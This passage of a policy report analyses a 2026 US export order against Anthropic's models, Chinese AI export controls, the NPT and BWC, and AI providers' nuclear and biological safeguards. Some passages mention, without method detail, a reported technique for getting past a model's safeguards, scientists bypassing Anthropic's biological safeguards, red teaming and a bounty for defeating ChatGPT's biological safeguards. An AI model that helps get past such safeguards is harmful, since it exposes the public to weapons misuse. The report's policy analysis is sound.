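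The department relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Lutnick put it in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Mayer Brown says the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners, but that it did not mention Fable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

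The full withdrawal came on June 30, when Anthropic announced it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable was available again on July 1. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warning of misuse.

Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments from his letter: Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed, but the letter set no criteria for this and no appeal procedure. Other AI companies therefore learned that the department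 might act against them without learning what would cause it to do so.

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in a June executive order. That process is officially voluntary, but companies may not see it as voluntary after watching a competitor lose its newest products for 18 days.

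### Whether the order was lawful

The order depends on three legal premises:

1. An AI model is an item that the Commerce Department can control, most plausibly as "technology".
2. Letting a foreign person use the model over the internet counts as exporting or releasing it.
3. A risk involving military intelligence in a few countries can justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

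Weights are information, but they count as technology only if they are also needed for some other item. Rozenshtein gives cyberattack software as an example of an item that export rules cover. The government could argue that a model able to find and exploit vulnerabilities provides the information needed to develop such software.

But Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary. The statute uses "necessary" and the regulations use "required", and both words mean more than "useful". If several other models could do the same job, as Anthropic found, it is hard to see how Fable was necessary for it. The regulations include "models" in their definition of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it can't have been written about today's AI.

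The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for widely available software. This looks like a weak defence, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable but had not given anyone a copy.

The second premise is the most doubtful. A release has to reveal technology or source code, and a customer who reads a model's reply sees neither its weights nor its design. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website after the order.

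The government's best answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. If a rival can rebuild part of a model from enough replies, then access to the model gives away some of what its weights contain.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares access to an AI model with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because BIS wrote an express exception for object code and has never written one for access to AI models. A better objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of questions. The risk of distillation might justify restricting customers who send questions by the million, but it is a weak reason to restrict someone who asks for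 help with a spreadsheet.

The government could also argue that the replies themselves are controlled technology. This avoids the difficulty about release, because the replies do reach the user. However, Lutnick's order named two models and no categories of information. Rozenshtein thinks the government would then have to justify a total ban on foreign access as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous replies. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were too weak.

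On the third premise, the rule that Lutnick cited lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Diversion often runs through a third country, so a rule covering only direct sales to China would be easy to evade. If a company cannot tell where its users are from, any foreign account might belong to a front. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing a risk.

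But this reasoning would justify a worldwide licence for almost any capable online service, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for one. It also does not easily explain the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, since the company knew who they were. Two weeks later the department exempted those employees for Mythos 5.

Lutnick also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. This power might support a worldwide control more easily, since it does not depend on military intelligence. But the statute's process for identifying such technologies involves other agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had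 followed this process.

Kessler later told the House committee that such letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications receive. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the department could skip the process for emerging technologies.

### If the concern were nuclear or biological

An order about nuclear or biological weapons would have a firmer legal basis in some respects. The biological catch-all applies in every country, so the department would not have to apply a rule about a few military-intelligence services to the whole world. The separate restrictions on US persons cover services as well as exports, so the government might not have to show that a model's reply is an export.

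The department also has more practice with such orders. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department fairly regularly sends private letters requiring licences for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Most have concerned semiconductors and chipmaking equipment for China, and they name particular customers. A letter covering every foreign user of a chatbot would still go far beyond that practice. For enrichment, the Energy Department might have a better claim to act, because it normally controls the relevant technology.

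Even a lawful order would cut off users whose work is unrelated to the risk it targets. The June order was about hacking, but it also took the models away from vaccine researchers and reactor engineers. A future order about pathogens would likewise take a model away from programmers.

### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

No court has ruled on any of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the model and its replies were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects. Legion dropped the case in July, after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn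 Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms the dismissal. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order comes from one side of the dispute.

Congress could settle part of the argument by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to regulate remote access as well as exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, five months before the June order (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency arguably has. Representative Gabe Amo, who supports the bill, said only that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access.

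The House and Senate versions of the act differ in ways that would decide whether it could support another order like the one in June. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers any foreign person who uses a network connection to reach any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk. If a model is one of those items, the House text would probably support such an order.

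The US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower. It covers only items on the control list, only people and organisations connected with certain countries, and only rented computing infrastructure. A person chatting with a finished model is not renting infrastructure, so the Senate bill would not have authorised the June order. The House text has no country limit, although Representative Michael Baumgartner told colleagues that the House bill applied to users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, a description that matches the Senate bill.

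The Senate bill addresses nuclear and biological risks together. One of its examples of a serious risk is the use of rented chips to train a model that substantially lowers the barrier to designing, making, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This would be difficult to apply before training, because the developer may know little about what the model will be able to do, and the cloud company renting out the chips will usually know even less. The bill also requires the Secretary to find that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, which suggests that a plausible worry about a future model would not be enough.

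Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported at the end of July that the act was awaiting a Senate vote and might pass as part of the annual defence bill. The text of that bill, released on December 8, would further restrict China's access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

### The November 2026 rule on chips

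BIS has restricted some remote use of computing power without waiting for Congress. US rules had long required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, but they generally did not stop a data centre in South-East Asia or the Middle East from renting the same chips to a Chinese company. Members of Congress called this the cloud loophole.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is easier to defend than the June order because it applies to the chips, which BIS can clearly control, so BIS does not have to argue that a customer's internet connection is an export.

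The rule is an indirect safeguard against weapons. It can make it harder for Chinese developers to train the next large general-purpose model, however they intend to use it. It can affect a company studying proteins and one building a shopping assistant alike, even if neither is doing anything dangerous. Work that needs only a few processors can continue as before.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be banned and 26 restricted (Yicai Global, 2026, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for settings such as national defence (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security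 risks*).

A Chinese magazine feature by 荣 (Rong, 2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the thresholds for restricted large models. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- training that took at least 10^26 calculations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability that ranks among the top ten in the world

The first threshold matches the one in the abandoned American rule. A model could stop meeting the third without any action by its developer, simply by dropping out of the top ten as competitors improve. For agents, the draft uses tests such as whether an agent can break a job into at least 20 steps or choose reliably among 200 outside tools.

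China's draft and the June order control almost opposite things. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through programming interfaces, so foreign customers could keep using a Chinese model that runs in China. The controls would apply if a developer installed an unpublished restricted model abroad, licensed the technology to a foreign company, or sold itself to one.

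That scope suggests that a large part of the draft's purpose is to keep valuable companies and know-how in China. Rong connects the draft with Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the takeover in April 2026. The commerce ministry also gives safety reasons, including preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, but a control designed around ownership is poorly suited to stopping misuse by a customer.

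Biology appears in the draft mainly as a separate subject, with five biomedicine technologies listed alongside the 23 for AI. Rong sorts the AI entries into large models, agents, chips and computing clusters. There is no separate group for scientific models, although an individual entry might still cover one. The size thresholds would not cover a protein-folding model with 130 million parameters, which is more than 15,000 times smaller than the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. A general-purpose model above that threshold would need a licence even if it contained no knowledge of proteins or uranium.

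### Models that anyone can download

Neither country's approach does much about models whose weights are already public. The 2025 American rule did not cover published weights, and the Chinese draft exempts technology made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Developers that keep their weights secret therefore face more regulation than those that publish them. According to Rong, the open-source versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are exempt from the Chinese controls, even though both models exceed 2 trillion parameters, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 is subject to them.

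A licence requirement cannot recall a file that people in many countries have already saved, so a control would have to apply before the first release. A government could make an exception to the exclusion for published information to cover the weights of models with proven dangerous abilities, as the United States has done for certain firearm files. The government would first need a reliable test for those abilities. In the United States, such an exception would also face free-speech objections, since the exclusion partly reflects constitutional protection.

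Chip controls can still have some effect after a model is published, because people without enough hardware cannot run a very large one. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. The 130-million-parameter protein model would need only about half a gigabyte even at four bytes per parameter, which would fit on a cheap laptop. The general-purpose models that might help in both fields are therefore easier to restrict through hardware than the specialist tools that only biologists use.

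Downloadable models also limit what a government gains by restricting closed ones. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked whether open-weight models already had the ability that worried him, and Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 suggest that they did. A determined foreign user who is denied a closed model loses only its advantage over the best downloadable one. Officials drafting a future order about biology or enrichment would have to measure that advantage separately in each field, since a downloadable model could be close behind in protein science and much further behind in nuclear engineering.

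## What the nuclear and biological treaties cover

The most relevant treaties are the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). They change much more slowly than export rules, but they bind nearly every country. Neither treaty mentions software, so whether they cover a particular use of AI depends on how they define the acts they ban.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

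The NPT has 191 parties. The five that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states, and all the others as non-nuclear-weapon states. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the UN disarmament office's copy of the text, contains four articles that matter here:

- Article I: nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them.
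- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states may not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek or receive help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. No party may supply them with such material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless safeguards will apply.
- Article IV: every party has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all of them promise to help exchange equipment, materials and scientific information for that purpose.

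Article I's ban on assistance binds only the five nuclear-weapon states and concerns help to countries, not to private groups. The supply rule in Article III binds every party but covers material and equipment, not information. If a company in one non-nuclear-weapon state supplied an AI model to a secret weapons programme in another, the receiving country would break Article II, but it is much less clear that the supplier's government would break the treaty by allowing the sale.

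India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### Counting uranium

IAEA inspectors check compliance mainly by accounting for nuclear material. The basic sum is the one a warehouse manager would use:

**unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 60 and ships 55. It should have 105 tonnes left. If inspectors measure 104.9 tonnes, they have to work out whether measurement error explains the missing 0.1 tonnes. They also use cameras, seals and samples to check that nobody has moved material or changed what a plant produces.

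This works because uranium doesn't multiply and nobody can download it. But it reveals almost nothing about calculations, which use no uranium.

The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement, in 1997 after its failure in Iraq. A state that adopts it must also declare research on developing enrichment processes, even if the work involves no nuclear material. The definition excludes basic science and improved maintenance, so a state would not have to declare an electricity company's purchasing forecast or software that predicts when a pump will fail. It probably would have to declare a government project to develop a new enrichment process, even if the project existed only on a computer.

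Inspectors still depend on the state to declare the project or on someone else to reveal it. Iran signed the Additional Protocol but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 parties, none of which may keep biological weapons. Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

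The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) judges agents and equipment by their intended purpose, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A flask that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory can therefore be unlawful in a weapons programme. Because the convention has no list of banned agents, it covers a newly designed organism without amendment, whereas officials may need months to add one to an export control list. The Seventh BWC Review Conference, in 2011, reaffirmed that Article I applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences "and in other fields of science", which can include computer science.

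UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the convention's other provisions, which are also broad. Article III bars parties from helping "anyone" acquire biological weapons, so it covers help to private groups as well as governments. Article IV requires each party to take whatever national measures are necessary to prevent such weapons on its territory. Article X protects peaceful exchange, much as Article IV of the NPT does.

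The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Governments are supposed to send each other annual reports on subjects such as their high-security laboratories, but many don't. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, and the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

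Material accounting would be a poor substitute because living organisms grow, so a laboratory could account for every vial and have more within days.

### Three cases

Consider a peaceful calculation, the same calculation done for a weapon, and a general-purpose AI model that could help with either.

The nuclear and biological treaties clearly permit peaceful calculations, such as an electricity company forecasting its fuel needs or a detergent manufacturer searching for a better enzyme. Both treaties also have articles on scientific exchange that encourage countries to share methods like these.

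Whether the NPT allows a secret weapons programme to use the same planning software depends first on the country. The five nuclear-weapon states may do calculations for their own weapons, as the United States does on El Capitan. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, but running a program is not by itself manufacture.

William Foster, then head of the US arms control agency, gave the best-known answer to this difficulty in 1968. He told senators that evidence of an intention to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach, while enrichment for a peaceful programme under safeguards would not in itself be a breach. On this reading, the purpose of a calculation matters more than its content. This is one government's interpretation, but without a similar one, Article II would apply only when a weapon was nearly finished.

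In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had done computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. This work did not model enrichment. The agency noted that the calculations were incomplete and that some of the modelling could also apply to conventional explosives. Information from other governments was an important part of its evidence because accounting for nuclear material could not have revealed the work.

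The BWC is clearer. It bans "development" separately from production, so development must include some work done before anyone makes the agent. Designing an agent on a computer as part of a weapons programme would very probably count. Sundaram argues in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* that using AI makes no difference, because the ban depends on the purpose of the work, not the means. Proving that purpose from a computer file would be difficult, since a vaccine developer might have a similar file.

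Neither treaty covers the general-purpose model itself, because it is not a nuclear weapon or a biological agent and its developers did not design it for hostile use. A government that deliberately used the model to help someone build a biological weapon would still break Article III of the BWC, which prohibits such assistance.

Article IV of the BWC comes closer than anything else in either treaty to requiring governments to regulate AI services. If a government knew that a public model was giving effective help with biological weapons and did nothing, other parties could reasonably argue that it had failed to take a necessary measure. The government might reply that its criminal law already banned the weapons. Neither side would have an easy case, because the convention leaves the choice of measures largely to each country.

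| Case | NPT | BWC | What an outsider could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful calculation | Lawful | Lawful | Nothing suspicious |
| Same calculation for a weapon | Evidence of a breach by a non-nuclear-weapon state; lawful for the five nuclear-weapon states | Very probably a breach by any party | Little, unless other evidence reveals the purpose |
| General-purpose model that could do either | Outside the treaty | Outside the ban, though governments have duties to prevent misuse | The model's existence, but rarely what each user does with it |

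### Gaps in scope and gaps in verification

A treaty has a gap in scope if it permits an act that its parties would want to ban, and a gap in verification if it bans the act but nobody can reliably check compliance. People often confuse the two when they say AI has outpaced the treaties, but the gaps need different remedies. A gap in scope calls for a wider definition, because more inspectors can't stop a lawful act, but a wider definition won't help inspectors find a hidden laboratory.

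*Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a student-competition paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, argues that new technologies are outpacing the BWC's definition of biological weapons and leaving an "accountability vacuum". It warns that AI could help create highly targeted or controllable agents, but Article I already prohibits such agents if they have no peaceful justification, however they were designed. The paper's argument is stronger for "cyber-biothreats". Someone who sabotages a laboratory's computers may do great harm without ever developing a biological agent, and the BWC probably doesn't cover that.

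For biological design, the BWC's main gap is in verification. The NPT also has a verification gap, since material accounting can't detect calculations, but its gap in scope is larger than the BWC's. The NPT has no general ban on one non-nuclear-weapon state helping another with software or advice.

The treaties also don't cover general-purpose AI models, but most countries would probably want to keep that gap. A ban on every model that could help with a weapon would cover much of modern AI, and it would be hard to reconcile with the promises in both treaties to share peaceful science.

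### Resolution 1540

Treaties mainly bind governments, which left a gap in controls on terrorists and smugglers. The UN Security Council addressed this gap by adopting Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network was exposed. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, and it binds every UN member, including countries outside the NPT.

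It places three main duties on governments:

1. They must not support non-state actors that try to acquire these weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or using the weapons, and from assisting or financing such attempts.
3. They must control related materials, through measures such as secure storage, border checks and export controls.

Resolution 1540 applies to non-state actors, meaning people or organisations acting without a state's lawful authority, such as a terrorist group or a rogue supplier. It does not apply to a government's own weapons programme, so it is more useful for biology than for enrichment, where the most likely offender is a state.

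The resolution is less clear about intangible transfers, which move knowledge without moving an object, for example by email, download or conversation. It doesn't use the term, but its "related materials" include technology that treaties or supplier groups cover, or that a country has put on its own control list, if the technology could be used for these weapons. Later Council resolutions do refer to controlling intangible transfers. The most sensible reading is that a government should control an emailed file of listed technology just as it would a printed copy.

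The resolution's duty to control exports largely follows the lists, so it doesn't help much with an unlisted general-purpose model. The duty to ban assistance is wider because it applies whatever tool the helper used. Knowingly using a chatbot to help a terrorist group develop a weapon should be a crime in every UN member state, even if no country has listed the chatbot, but whether it is one depends on each country's law. The committee that monitors the resolution collects reports and helps arrange support for countries, but it has no inspectors.

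### AI at the 2026 NPT conference

NPT parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh review conference met in New York for four weeks, ending on May 22, 2026, and failed to agree on a final document, as the previous two had. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. US diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of criticism of the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

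At the 11th NPT review conference, AI was discussed mostly in relation to the command of existing weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reported that the first draft called for humans to keep control over nuclear weapons at all times, and that several countries wanted it to deal more fully with AI in command and communication systems. The second revision strengthened the wording on human control and added language on reducing the risks from AI. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the third revision replaced all of this with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". InDepthNews (2026) reported that only Russia had opposed the earlier language on AI in command systems.

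The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet, never put the fourth and last revision forward for adoption, so even the weak wording has no formal standing. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu as pointing out that the treaty's legal commitments remain. The next review conference is due in 2031.

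The lost sentences would have made little difference to enrichment modelling, because a promise to keep humans in charge of launching weapons doesn't affect software that helps someone build one. In January, Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) had warned in *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore* that NPT debates concentrated on military AI and neglected the tools that might help inspectors.

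They wanted governments and the IAEA to hold a technical dialogue on AI and verification, and to set up a centre to train power-plant operators in developing countries. Both ideas are modest and would not require a change to the treaty. The IAEA could start on either before 2031 if its members paid for it.

### The biological talks in late 2026

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include verification, scientific developments and national laws. It also has to recommend two new mechanisms, one to review science and one to support peaceful cooperation. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a recommendation.

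The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the group's chair circulated that October, is cautiously worded. On new technology, it encourages countries to stay vigilant, make "voluntary use" of forecasting methods and share what they learn. The convention's small support unit would collect expert opinions within its existing resources. The draft would also set up a platform for voluntary transparency exercises, while acknowledging that these are no substitute for verification.

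The group met again in August 2026 and had only five negotiating days left afterwards. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on the scientific mechanism, including how often it would report to governments. Transfer controls remained a serious dispute. Some countries wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work, while others wanted to protect their right to refuse risky exports. AI makes that dispute harder to resolve, because one country may want to share a design tool that another wants to restrict.

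On December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the reconvened group in Geneva by video message that the convention still had no permanent scientific body, no dedicated cooperation mechanism and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The parties decide on anything the group agrees, normally at the review conference in 2027.

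A scientific body would be the easiest of these to defend. It could tell diplomats which claims about AI have laboratory evidence and which rest on a benchmark score. Sundaram notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already has a technical secretariat studying AI. Its advice couldn't expose a secret programme, but it could stop governments from arguing for years about what the technology can do.

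### The American plan for AI verification

President Trump offered a more ambitious remedy in September 2025, when he promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The United States had itself rejected the inspection protocol in 2001.

Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, propose using AI to look for signs of unusual engineering in genetic data. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* considers research papers, purchasing networks and satellite images, and argues that enforcement would need purpose-built systems that people can audit. Georgetown Security Studies Review more modestly suggests using AI to sort and interpret the information that governments already exchange.

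The case for the more modest version is stronger because false alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world has 20,000 legitimate laboratories and ten secret weapons laboratories. An AI system that catches 90 percent of the weapons laboratories and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 9 weapons laboratories and 200 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent, the system would flag 20 innocent laboratories, and about one alarm in three would be real.

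Even the better list would be useful only if inspectors could visit the laboratories on it. Without inspections, an AI system would mostly produce unverified accusations. Governments would also want to know who had trained the system and whose laboratories were used as its standard for normal activity, especially if an American company had built it.

The proposal does not appear to have led to a working system or an agreed plan for one. Guterres complained about verification almost 15 months after Trump's speech.

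### Lewis's objection to a new agreement

Governments could negotiate a new treaty on AI, since the old ones are so hard to improve. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank, calls this idea "disconnected from reality". Calls for an agreement had grown that August after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria.

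Lewis sets out three conditions for an agreement. The countries must see the same danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must agree that the danger needs action. And there must be few enough of them to reach a deal, which in Lewis's view rules out starting at the United Nations or giving companies an equal role in the negotiations.

Lewis thinks the first two conditions are missing. Russia's thinking is unclear, and China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without slowing down. An agreement without China would have limited value, but China might also join talks to hold back the United States. Lewis says that in earlier negotiations on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. An AI treaty based on computing power or model size would be open to the same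 tactic.

The events of 2026 mostly support Lewis on participation. One sentence about Iran contributed to the failure of a conference of 130 countries, and the BWC group spent four years on largely voluntary measures. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the NPT between themselves before other countries joined, so a deal between the United States and China could be a first step towards a wider one.

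Lewis is less convincing on the history of biological weapons, claiming that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Attacks have still been rare, and Lewis is right that such weapons are unpredictable and hard to use, but the actual record is less reassuring than the one Lewis describes.

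The history of the BWC supports both sides. Governments banned a whole class of weapons without first solving verification, which suggests that Lewis's opponents need not wait for a perfect inspection system. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. An AI agreement without verification could be violated in the same way, and copies of a model would be much easier to hide than a weapons factory.

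Lewis's objection is therefore stronger against a comprehensive new treaty than against additions to existing agreements, and Lewis also asks what those agreements need. Formally amending them would be almost as hard as creating a new treaty. An amendment to the NPT needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. It then binds only the countries that ratify it.

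BWC parties have an easier route, because their review conferences can agree on how to interpret the convention without ratification. In 2027 they could confirm that designing a biological weapon with AI counts as development, even before anyone makes the agent. This would still need consensus, but governments would give up nothing they may lawfully do now, and it would remove an excuse that a future violator might try.

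### One instrument for both fields

The argument for a single agreement is that the same general-purpose model can pose both nuclear and biological risks. A company may test one model for both, and a government may receive a warning about misuse before anyone knows which weapon the user had in mind. Under separate agreements, the bodies in charge could require different tests or each assume that the other was responsible.

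Beyond that, the fields have little in common that a treaty could use. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and lets all its parties enrich uranium, while the BWC allows nobody a biological weapon. A joint treaty would have to preserve this difference or renegotiate the NPT's central bargain, which no nuclear-weapon state is likely to accept. Joint inspections also make little sense, because an inspector skilled at measuring uranium has no special ability to judge why a laboratory is growing a microbe, and a combined inspectorate might need access to the secrets of two industries.

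A shared instrument like Resolution 1540 can work well by requiring every country to have certain laws and leaving inspection to other bodies. Governments could build on it with common guidance on AI, covering when knowingly providing assistance through a model is a crime, how to treat intangible transfers, and whom a company should tell when it finds a serious attempt at misuse. The resolution's committee already deals with both fields, so governments would not need to create a new organisation.

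Guidance of this kind would be fairly cheap, and a country could adopt it before its rivals did. It would not stop a government from using AI in its own enrichment programme, so the world would still depend on inspectors and intelligence agencies to find the enrichment plant.

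## Safeguards in general-purpose AI services

Governments and exporters rarely see what someone asks a chatbot, but the company that runs the model can, and it can apply safeguards to each request, whether about uranium or proteins. Companies' safeguards for the two subjects have been quite different. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

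### From testing to human review

Before releasing a model, a provider can have specialists try to get dangerous help from it, a practice called red teaming. The results help the provider decide what other protections the model needs. Export law can complicate these tests when the specialists are foreign. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said Google would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability without suitable protections, and that as of July none had reached that level.

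Developers also train the model to decline dangerous requests while answering ordinary ones. This refusal training changes the model's weights. The other safeguards run outside the model, on the provider's servers.

A plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 describes fast classifiers that check the request and the reply while the model is still writing, and slower ones that examine conversations afterwards, when there is time for analysis that takes more computation. A small model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model, and human reviewers would decide the difficult cases.

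Account checks determine which safeguards a customer gets. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, the public version. Google similarly gives trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners wider access to its models.

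Customers with genuine credentials may still break a provider's rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards, including those that block users from certain regions. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended any harm, so breaking a provider's rules is weak evidence that someone wants a weapon.

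Companies also invite outsiders to look for failures. OpenAI's latest competition offers up to $50,000 for a general method of defeating ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, to find out whether the company's models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Neither could do this alone, because the agency had to keep much of its knowledge classified and the company had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming the models in a secure environment, and the two organisations then built a classifier with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

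Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of indicators. These separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
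3. Using examples from the NNSA, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked that the results matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the test.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and labelled the other 5.2 percent as harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* had to correct its first version on this point. The classifier flagged none of the harmless queries, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct overall.

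The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 / 5.2). If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. It is encouraging that the classifier flagged none of these, but one that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would still flag none of the 80 about one time in five.

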